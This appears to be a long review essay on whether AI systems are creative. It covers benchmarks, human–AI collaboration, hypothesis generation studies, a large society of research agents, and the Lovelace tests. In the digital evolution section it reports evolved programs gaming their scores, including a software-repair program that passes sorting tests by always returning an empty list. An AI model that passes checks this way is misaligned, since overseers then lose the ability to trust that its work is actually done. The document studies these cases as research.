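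The human lead in AGC-Bench is narrow, and chance may account for it. The best of 201 people will usually beat the best of 80 models even if the two groups are equally good. Beaty and colleagues acknowledge that people made up about the same share of the top 30 as of all contestants, 72 per cent. The choice of judge could also reverse the overall result. The judge they trained gave the models an average of 33.5 out of 50 and the people 22.1. A prompt warning it against favouring models reduced the gap from 11.4 points to 7.4.

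A firmer result is that people's abilities were more specialised than models'. A measure of how consistently a contestant performed across the five tasks was 0.64 for models and 0.42 for people. A model that is good at metaphors is therefore more likely to be good at design too than a person who is good at metaphors.

### Working with a person or with GPT-4o

People often use a model as a partner, and it can affect their ideas as well as contribute its own. *Creative or Uncreative Partner* describes an experiment at Pennsylvania State University that randomly assigned people to work with either another person (68 pairs) or GPT-4o (72 people). The partners took turns listing uses for common objects and writing short stories.

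In *Q&A* (McAuliffe, 2026), two of the researchers, Roger Beaty and Clin Lai, explain that the human pairs thought of about ten uses for each object, while the people working with GPT-4o reached about 12. The model's ideas were about four times as long, at about 13 words against three. They seemed more original at first, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. Automatic measures of originality can give longer answers higher scores because they are more likely to include something unusual.

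Human pairs produced more varied ideas than pairs of a person and GPT-4o, and the difference grew as the sessions went on. Part of this might be expected, because all 72 people who worked with GPT-4o shared the same partner, while each person in a human pair had a different one. But people's own ideas were also less varied when they worked with GPT-4o. Lai cautiously suggests that they may have been less engaged.

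The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o made participants less creative than they would have been without it. A human pair also takes up two people's time. Someone with no colleague available needs to know how working with GPT-4o compares with working alone or using another source of ideas. PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* covers an experiment that included another source, in which 202 students in Germany worked with another person, with Google or with ChatGPT. The human pairs were again more original. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and neither experiment shows how people would do with the models of late 2026.

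### Many copies of a good idea

Scoring ideas one at a time cannot measure their variety, because variety is a property of the whole collection. The hundred people with the same idea for a brick are one example. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas might each count as novel against the existing literature and yet "collapse onto a handful of templates".

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* reports an extreme case of repetition, in which the word "ocean" appeared in more than 90 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's lists for the Divergent Association Task. "Ocean" is a good answer in any one list, since it has little to do with most other nouns. A person who saw a single list would have no reason to suspect that nearly all the others contained it.

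People may not get different ideas by turning from one repetitive model to another. Lai notes that research increasingly finds similar answers from different models, and the largest test of scientific ideas supports this for models without reasoning. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models to propose hypotheses for the same research puzzles. The hypotheses from the 19 models that answer without reasoning were more alike than those from any other group. Those from the seven reasoning models varied more, and their variety was statistically indistinguishable from that of human scientists' hypotheses.

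Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, measure variety within a single model. They have it generate ten possible next steps for a problem or story, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the semantic entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the total probability of group c. Ten rewordings of one idea form a single group, so H is 0. Five equally likely ideas give log 5, or about 1.6, however many ways the model has of wording them. On this measure variety stayed level or fell as Llama models grew from 8 billion parameters to 405 billion, and as Vicuna models grew from 7 billion to 33 billion. Tan and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers may narrow the range of what larger models consider. Most of the models in this comparison are old, however, and Bao's results suggest that reasoning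 may have changed the picture.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

The quality of a research idea depends on what happens when someone carries it out. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing to compare ideas from a language model with ideas from experts. The reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel but less feasible. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), when experts later carried out ideas of both kinds, the model's advantage disappeared and reviewers rated the finished projects based on human ideas higher.

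This history shows a general problem with judging ideas from proposals alone. An idea can seem novel because nobody has tried it, but sometimes nobody has tried it because it won't work. Reviewers of a proposal can tell that an idea is untried much more easily than they can tell whether it will work. The models are now old, but the problem also applies to any study of newer models that doesn't test the proposed ideas.

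### What 6,749 scientists thought

Bao and colleagues' study stops there too, but it is far larger, and its judges knew the subject unusually well. The researchers started from 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, with some in chemistry and the social sciences. They left out the main preprint server for computer science and mathematics, partly because models have probably read its papers in training. The procedure had four steps:

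1. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the scientific puzzle, the background and the scientists' own hypotheses from each paper.
2. A filter discarded any puzzle or background that gave the scientists' hypotheses away.
3. The 26 models, which came from eight providers, each proposed as many hypotheses as the scientists had.
4. The scientists received five of these for their own paper, chosen to differ as much as possible. They rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it.

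Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, which provided 25,139 sets of ratings. The scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI and did not rate their own hypotheses for comparison. The ratings therefore show which of the models' ideas scientists prefer, but not whether scientists or models have better ideas.

The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. They considered these less novel, but more feasible and more likely to be true. An idea's probability of being true counted more than twice as much as its novelty in their willingness to pursue it. The scientists may prefer familiar ideas, as Bao and colleagues suggest, but they also have good reasons to believe their own hypotheses, including data that the models did not have. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue any of the ideas, even though they rated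 them no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability.

These preferences may explain how science could become narrower even if the models' suggestions are varied. If a reasoning model offers ten different hypotheses and most researchers pick the one nearest to what they already think, the variety is lost when they choose. Bao and colleagues found that research in medicine, the field most receptive to the models' ideas, had become more concentrated since 2022, although the timing alone doesn't show that AI was responsible.

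### Predicting that nothing will happen

All 26 models hardly ever proposed a substantive null hypothesis, which predicts no effect where one might expect one, for example that a popular supplement does nothing for memory. Scientists proposed one in only 0.8 per cent of papers, but every model did so much less often. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where the scientists had proposed a null hypothesis, no model did so for the same puzzle. Giving the models more of the paper, or letting them search the web, didn't close the gap.

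Bao and colleagues' main explanation is that journals prefer positive findings, so models learn from a literature with few null results. Training models to please people might also contribute, but versions without that training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. The scientists also had the advantage of preliminary results and experience that no prompt could supply. Some may have chosen their hypotheses after seeing the data.

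Bao and colleagues argue that the missing null hypotheses matter, even though they appear in less than one paper in a hundred, because they mark the limits of a theory. For example, someone who only asks what a drug improves will be slow to discover that it doesn't help. The omission also shows that a set of ideas can be as varied as people's on a general measure and still leave out a whole kind of idea.

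### Can models judge novelty?

Researchers could use models to sort through thousands of proposals if the models judged ideas as scientists do. Bao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research the same instructions for rating ideas as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35. The models rated almost everything as fairly good, whereas the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. The models also rated hypotheses written by models as more novel than the scientists' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 in DeepSeek-R1's ratings and by 6.67 to 4.36 in Gemini's.

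Training on the scientists' ratings helped. A version of Qwen3-14B trained on biology picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated more novel 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Reviewers of conference papers agree on which of two papers is better only 61 per cent of the time, though comparing whole papers may be harder. Bao and colleagues point out that such a model learns current taste, so it would need updating as a field changes. In Wiggins' terms, it learns the community's E at one moment.

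### Choosing the question

Each model in Bao's study received a puzzle that a scientist had already found. Choosing a question is a separate task, and models seem to be weaker at it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do. This need not contradict Bao's finding about reasoning models, because the puzzles gave each model a different starting point for each paper, whereas a model asked for ideas about a whole field has to find its own.

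*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models, including Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, write research proposals. Reviewers rated a sample of them alongside human papers from 2026, without being told which was which. They scored the proposals lower on every measure of quality, with the largest gap, about 26 points, in expected success. The comparison was uneven for two reasons. The human papers described work that somebody had chosen to carry out and publish, so many bad ideas had already been dropped. Reviewers also labelled the models' documents as AI-generated far more often than the human ones, so the blinding was not very effective.

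### Nine hundred and thirty-six agents

The largest experiment of this kind let models do the research as well as propose it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a November preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. For twelve weeks, 35 human-run laboratories operated 936 agents, about two thirds of them based on Claude models. People provided the computers, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and reviewed one another's work.

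Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 of these studies with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the texts on a ten-point scale, with authorship hidden. The agents' papers scored about two points higher for experimental rigour and for not overstating claims, but 0.39 lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. Times Higher Education reported the comparison under the headline *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026).

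The ratings are weak evidence for either claim. The agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured system for replicating results. The same project also tested 21 set-ups in which a model judges papers from the text alone, and all of them failed a simple check that used papers with scrambled words. The Gemini judges also worked from text alone. If they favour machine-written ideas, as the judges in Bao's study did, the true gap in novelty is larger than 0.39.

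A second comparison depends less on a judge's general impression. It covers continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones, which was the agents' most popular topic:

| Share of papers that | 166 human papers | 125 agent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem | 90% | 20% |
| Proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one | 76% | 11% |

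The agents usually diagnosed a fault in a test they had built themselves and stopped there. The table exaggerates the difference between their studies and the human papers, because the human papers had all been selected by major conferences, which favour new methods, and the agents' studies had not. But selection probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

The agents also tended to converge. Maier reports that in controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. But they readily reported null results. Only 22.6 per cent of their studies supported the main hypothesis, after the organisers had begun giving negative results the same credit as positive ones. So the models' reluctance to predict null results doesn't carry over to publishing them, at least when they earn equal credit. The agents did worse at interpreting these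 results. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68 per cent treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect.

The 20 per cent figure applies to these agents, with these tools and twelve weeks of work, and is not a limit on what models can do. OpenAI's proof of the untwisting lemma, which Li had tried and failed to prove, appeared while many researchers were saying that agents check work well but have few new ideas. However, that model had a precise question to answer, while the agents mostly had to decide which questions were worth asking.

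## The Lovelace tests: must the process be creative as well as the product?

OpenAI's model worked on a precise question that somebody else had chosen. A critic could say that such a program only follows orders, which is the oldest objection to the idea of a creative machine. Ada Lovelace raised it in 1843 in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished building. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

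Lovelace's objection is about where the method comes from. If people supply every step, the result may be new, but the machine has only carried out the steps. People don't have to know the answer in advance. Elsewhere in the notes, she points out that the engine could evaluate a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as somebody knew which operations to perform.

Turing (1950) answered several versions of the objection. One is that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from teaching or well-known principles. Another is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing wrote that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out what they would do, or had done so carelessly. He expected critics to attribute the surprise to his own mind, but thought the same would then apply to surprises from a person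 or a book.

Turing's proposal for learning machines is a better answer to Lovelace. He suggested writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. A teacher who rewards good results doesn't need to know how to achieve them, so the program may find a method that the teacher could not have ordered it to use. Turing had taught one such program a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success.

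In *The Creative Mind*, Boden divides the issue into four questions:

1. Can ideas from computing help explain how human creativity is possible?
2. Could a computer ever do things that at least appear creative?
3. Could a computer ever appear to recognise creativity, in its own work or in other people's?
4. Could a computer ever really be creative, so that the credit does not all belong to the programmer?

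Boden answers yes to the first three questions, and Move 37 is good evidence for a yes to the second. She does not consider the fourth a scientific question. It depends partly on whether a computer's symbols mean anything to the computer, which is a philosophical problem, and partly on a moral decision about how people should treat machines, so no game of Go could settle it.

### An output that its designers cannot explain

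Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, wanted a test that a programmer could not pass by trickery, as they thought the Turing test encouraged programmers to do. Mark Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, restates their conditions. An artificial agent A, designed by a human H, passes if and only if:

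- A produces an output, O.
- A produced O by processes that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
- H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced O.

The requirement of repeatable processes is meant to exclude accidents. tra38 (2015), in *The Lovelace Test Responds*, quotes an example from the 2001 paper in which a robot on a car assembly line attaches the spare tyre to the bumper instead of leaving it for the boot. Some designers happen to see the mistake as the beginnings of a new kind of car. Bringsjord and colleagues would give the robot no credit, and tra38 asks who should get it, since the designers didn't have the idea either. The designers still seem the best candidates, because they saw a use for the mistake and the robot would not have.

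If a programming bug caused the mistake, the robot would repeat it on every car. The robot would then satisfy the repeatability condition as Riedl words it, and would fail the test only because its programmers could find the bug and explain the mistake.

Being unable to explain an output is also different from being unable to predict it. Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the rest. But Turing knew how the program worked and could have explained any answer, so the program would fail the Lovelace test.

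Bringsjord and colleagues dismissed Turing's argument from surprise. They thought computers do unintended things because people are not clever or careful enough, which has nothing to do with originating anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* replies that people originate something in almost every conversation, since they produce new sentences that suit the circumstances. If that is all origination means, language models now do it constantly. Bringsjord and colleagues must have meant something more demanding, which they try to specify with the condition about explanation.

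### Does a network pass because nobody can trace its workings?

Suppose a language model writes a good sonnet, and its developers wonder why the ninth line mentions a lighthouse. If they have saved the model's parameters, the prompt and the random numbers used in sampling, they can run the program again and inspect every multiplication. They can also describe how training produced the parameters. Neither account would explain the lighthouse in terms a person could follow.

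Whether the model passes depends on what counts as an explanation. If a record of every calculation is enough, no program can pass. Riedl reports a similar criticism, that anyone with the resources to build a system could also explain its output, given enough time. For a learning system, they could work out what data it must have learned from.

If an explanation has to be one that people can follow, the Lovelace test becomes too easy to pass. A network that labels photographs as cats or dogs may be just as hard to interpret as one that writes sonnets, but nobody would call its labels creative. An inability to trace how a network works is therefore not evidence that it is creative.

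Selmer Bringsjord discussed this difficulty in an interview, Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), before today's language models existed. He expected the makers of neural networks to claim a pass because their systems were black boxes. He answered that the tasks were too simple to count. People already understand what it means for a car to stay in its lane, and they know an algorithm for perfect play in Go exists, even if no computer could finish running it. A novel would be different, because nobody has an algorithm for writing like Flannery O'Connor. He said a machine would get his attention if it wrote a novel "of the right sort" without using stored passages.

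This amounts to an extra condition, that nobody knows an algorithm for the task, and it excludes too much. A program that listed every possible proof in order of length and checked each one would eventually find a proof of any provable statement. Like perfect play in Go by exhaustive search, this would take far too long to be useful. But if the existence of such an algorithm disqualifies AlphaGo, it also disqualifies every proof, including those by human mathematicians.

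The test also makes creativity depend on how much the designers know. If researchers worked out exactly why the model chose a lighthouse, the model would no longer pass, even though neither the sonnet nor the process behind it had changed. We would still credit Kekulé with the benzene ring if a neuroscientist could explain how he thought of it. Boden's first question assumes that creativity can be explained, and her answer seems a good reason to reject the condition.

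### Riedl's replacement

Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 test leaves the designer out and works as follows:

1. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact, t, such as a story, and a set of constraints, C, which can be anything that words can express.
2. A human referee who knows the type well may veto the challenge if it would be unrealistic for an average person.
3. The agent makes an artefact, o.
4. The agent passes if the evaluator is satisfied that o is a valid example of t and meets every constraint in C.

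In Riedl's example, the agent has to write a story in which aliens kidnap a boy who has fallen in love, and the girl he loves teams up with a talking cat to save the world. The story need not be better than one an unskilled person could write. Riedl favours stories because inventing them takes common sense, planning and an understanding of what other people think and feel.

To compare agents, each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another for each new challenge until the agent fails. If H is now the set of evaluators, and nᵢ is the number of the first challenge that the agent fails with evaluator i, its score is

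Σ nᵢ / |H|

Riedl describes this as the mean number of challenges passed, but it also counts the one the agent failed. If three evaluators see the first failure at challenges 5, 8 and 11, the formula gives 8, although the agent passed an average of 7. This is easy to correct, but differences in difficulty between constraints are harder to allow for. Giving the cat a particular name, for example, is much easier than ending every chapter with a pun that the plot later turns into a literal event. Riedl leaves measuring difficulty for future work.

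In 2014 no story generator could pass, mostly because they needed a description of the story's world in advance. Current language models can easily handle the aliens and the talking cat. They are more likely to make mistakes when a challenge has many constraints or requires exact counting, though a model that can run code can check its own counts. An average person would make mistakes too, and the referee has to veto anything that such a person could not realistically do. If a model can meet nearly every challenge the referee allows, its score mostly reflects how long the evaluators keep going, so the test compares weak systems better than strong ones. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) also objects that the test needs "massive human intervention".

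The test provides some evidence about process, although the evaluator sees only the product. With 1,000 possible constraints, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. No system could store a story for each set, so an agent that keeps passing must be composing its stories in some way.

Lovelace could accept all this and keep her objection, because the test measures how well an agent does what people order it to do. Each added constraint also means that more of the story's ideas come from the evaluator. If the agent originates anything, it does so in the parts nobody asked for, such as what the cat says, and these don't affect the score.

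### Doing something creative and being creative

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (April 2026), Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi distinguish functionalist creativity, which depends on whether the product is new, surprising and valuable, from ontological creativity, which depends on how the product came about and on the maker and its surroundings. Seashells have only functionalist creativity, since people find them beautiful and surprising but nature did not set out to make them. Franceschelli and Musolesi think that agents built on language models have functionalist creativity, though not in its highest form, and lack important parts of ontological creativity.

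They credit these agents with some progress over language models used alone. An agent can evaluate a draft and revise it before answering, which resembles psychologists' descriptions of the creative process. It can also respond to other agents and to a changing environment. But they find three gaps:

- Motivation: agents work on tasks that come from outside, and not because the task interests them.
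- Continual learning: what an agent does in one session leaves no trace on the language model itself.
- Intention: an agent follows a programmed routine, cannot decline to produce an output, and has no personality or purposes of its own.

Franceschelli and Musolesi connect all three to a lack of consciousness. They conclude that intelligence may be enough to do something creative, but that being creative also requires sentience under the stricter philosophical definitions.

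Motivation seems the least convincing of these requirements. Bach wrote many of his cantatas on a weekly schedule because his job required it. The research that Franceschelli and Musolesi cite shows that people tend to be more creative when a task interests them. This makes interest a cause of creativity in people, but it doesn't show that all creativity requires interest.

Continual learning matters more over a career than in a single work. A pianist who could no longer form lasting memories might still improvise a fine solo, but would have trouble developing a style from one year to the next. Some agents are somewhat better off than this pianist because they can save notes and tools for later use, although the model that uses them stays the same.

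### Does learning from human text confine a system?

Franceschelli and Musolesi's argument that these agents cannot transform a domain depends on how language models produce text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Training starts by bringing the model's probabilities close to those of human writing. Everything the agent does is a sample from the model, even when it writes a new tool for itself. According to Franceschelli and Musolesi, the agent can therefore fill gaps in a domain but cannot go beyond what people have already conceived.

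A standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so it could produce any text unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely tokens. The argument that sampling rules out texts that break with existing ideas therefore has to be that such texts are too improbable to matter.

Checking the results can make a small probability matter a great deal. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a theorem by a route that no mathematician would try. If it makes 50,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

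1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

Proof software can then pick out the successful attempt. AlphaGo's search similarly selected a move that its network, trained on human games, had rated very unlikely.

Training by trial and error goes further and changes the probabilities themselves. One common method rewards good outputs while penalising the model for moving away from its original distribution, p. If r(x) is the reward for a text and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is a new distribution

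π(x) = p(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one text has an original probability of one in a billion and earns a reward of 1, while every other text earns 0. With β at 0.04, training multiplies its odds by e²⁵, or about 72 billion, and its new probability is about 98.6 per cent. Human writing still influences the result, because p is part of the formula. In practice the model must also come across a rewarded text before training can reinforce it, and at odds of one in a billion it probably never would without easier problems to learn from first.

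Franceschelli and Musolesi partly allow for this. They say a model will not choose an action that breaks with previous understanding unless fine-tuning, further training after the first stage, has moved it away from what it learned from people. This is a large exception, since they also describe fine-tuning by reinforcement learning as common practice.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton had made the strongest reply a year earlier, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that a system can discover what people fail to appreciate if it learns from the consequences of its own actions, but not if it learns only from human data or from people's opinions of its output. Their examples include AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from DeepMind. It learned first from about 100,000 formal proofs by people, and then from about 100 million more that it generated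 by working with a proof checker.

The reply is convincing where a reliable check exists. Even there, a proof checker applies fixed rules of logic. It can reward a system for departing from familiar methods, as the proof of the 9/4 upper bound did, but not for changing what counts as a proof or for proposing a definition that becomes useful only years later. A model that learns from people's ratings of its poems has no such independent check, and training will tend to pull it towards what the raters already like. So learning from human text does not in itself confine a system, though the lack of any other standard might.

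Franceschelli and Musolesi also make an argument that does not depend on sampling. They say agents can extrapolate beyond the examples they have seen but cannot yet "hyperpolate", or add or remove one of the dimensions along which the examples vary. Someone who had seen only flat maps would be hyperpolating if they thought of height. GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions, which Franceschelli and Musolesi regard as closer to extrapolation.

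Restricting a model's training data could help to test this. *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models* (Chutaux, 2026) treats creativity as relative to the world that the training data describe. In its experiments, a network trained on a set of pictures mostly stayed close to them, while a different network that also used literature from the same period varied more in form. The same restriction could be applied in science. If a model trained only on chemistry published before 1865 proposed a ring for benzene, it could not have read the answer, and it would be crossing a boundary that chemists had already defined.

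### Creatures that fell over

Some programs that learn nothing from human text find solutions their designers never imagined. In digital evolution, a computer breeds new simulated creatures or short programs from those that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' own accounts of the results.

In 1994 Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could travel across the ground, so he scored them on their average speed. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and a few of these added a somersault to get further. Sims had to give each creature time to settle before he started measuring.

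Another researcher tried to evolve creatures that jumped by scoring them on the height of their centre of gravity. This occasionally produced tall towers that did not move. He then scored the creatures on the height reached by the block that started nearest the ground. Evolution produced a long pole with a heavy head, which kicked its foot into the air as it toppled.

Evolved programs did similar things. A system for repairing software had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no items that could be out of order.

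In all these cases the solution did well on the written score but was useless to the person who wrote that score. But the same kind of process also produced a solution that its designers valued. Antoine Cully and colleagues searched for ways a simulated six-legged robot could walk with its feet on the ground for different proportions of the time, so that a damaged robot would have alternatives. They assumed that the robot couldn't walk without using its feet at all, but the search produced a solution in which it turned onto its back and walked on its elbows.

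The same process of random changes and selection produced both the falling towers and the elbow walk, but they differ in how well they meet the standards of value. Wiggins' framework has one set of evaluation rules, E, whereas these experiments have at least two standards, the score in the program and what the designer wanted. The towers do well only on the score, and the elbow walk does well on both.

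Neither Lovelace test settles the matter. Sims could explain his towers once he had watched them fall, so they fail the 2001 test, but the elbow walk fails it for the same reason. In Riedl's test, the evaluator must accept the artefact as a valid example of its type, so an evaluator who had asked for a walking creature could reject a tower that met every written constraint. The result depends on the evaluator's unwritten expectations, and Cully's were wrong about what was possible.

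The designer is best placed to judge whether a solution does the intended job, because the score was only a stand-in for what the designer wanted. A solution that fails at that job may still be valuable to someone else. An animator who needed a comic fall, for example, might be delighted with one of Sims' towers. It is reasonable to call the tower creative if one adds that it scored well without doing what Sims intended.

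### Product and process

Ritchie would judge programs by their products alone, as people usually judge composers. Boden suggested in 2010 that an art program would pass a version of the Turing test if people could not tell its work from a human's or saw as much aesthetic value in it. Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, tried both standards on 46 Polish master's students of cognitive science or computer science. They had to identify the machine-made image in each of five pairs, and then judge three images one at a time. Most of the machine-made images came from DALL-E 2, an old model. The students had difficulty telling machine-made images from human-made ones, and in some conditions did no better than chance. In a separate task, they gave the two kinds similar ratings.

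The ratings covered only two images of each kind, and Gajewska took the DALL-E 2 images from OpenAI's social media posts to ensure their quality. Such selection can affect the result, because judging the product alone gives the model credit for the taste of the person who selected it. Gajewska describes an experiment by Köbis and Mossink in which people could not reliably tell a language model's poems from human ones when a person had picked out the model's best.

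It is also impossible to tell from the product alone whether a system came up with an idea or had it stored. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a creature with a stored response to everything that could happen to it. It would behave exactly like an intelligent person, but the standard view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it would not be intelligent. A stored answer is not even P-creative, so judging Boden's less demanding kind of novelty also requires some knowledge of the process.

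Sarathy and Scheutz would observe the process directly, by giving a robot a MacGyver problem and watching whether it explores, notices relevant features of its surroundings and uses them. This test estimates how likely the robot is to be acting creatively, and would reveal whether it was retrieving a stored answer. But observers can easily set the requirement too high by insisting on a process that looks impressive. Digital evolution is among the simplest methods, yet it found a way of walking that experts had thought impossible. A more modest requirement is that the system arrived at the idea itself and that some part of it could identify the idea as worth keeping.

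### Intention and acceptance

How much intention matters seems to depend on the kind of work. Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* was an ordinary urinal before he submitted it to an exhibition in 1917, and the case for calling it creative depends on what he meant by submitting it. The steps of a proof, however, are valid or invalid whatever its author meant.

Intention also comes in stronger and weaker forms. An agent has intentions in a weak sense if it has a goal, considers several ways of reaching it and rejects some of them, much as a program can meet Wiggins' self-awareness condition merely by having access to its own rules. Franceschelli and Musolesi require more, since they follow the view that an intentional state must be one that its owner could consciously experience. There is no agreed test for this, so if creativity required it, people could know everything about how a program found a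 proof and still be unable to say whether finding it was creative. Requiring conscious intention is a reasonable position on Boden's fourth question but a poor way to compare programs.

According to the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, a new idea counts as creative only when a field's gatekeepers accept it and it becomes part of the domain. This specifies whose evaluation counts and allows for changes of taste. Oddly, it also implies that if referees wrongly rejected a proof and changed their minds ten years later, the proof would become creative on that day, although its author had done nothing new.

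Communities can also be prejudiced. In a study by Ragot, Martin and Cojean that Gajewska cites, people gave paintings higher ratings for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the researchers presented them as human work. Changing a painting's label does not make it more novel, so people were partly rating their beliefs about the painter.

Acceptance is therefore better treated as evidence of value than as part of what makes something creative. The evidence is stronger when the people judging have something to lose. Professional Go players risked losing games when they adopted moves they had once dismissed, whereas gallery visitors lose nothing if they misjudge a picture.
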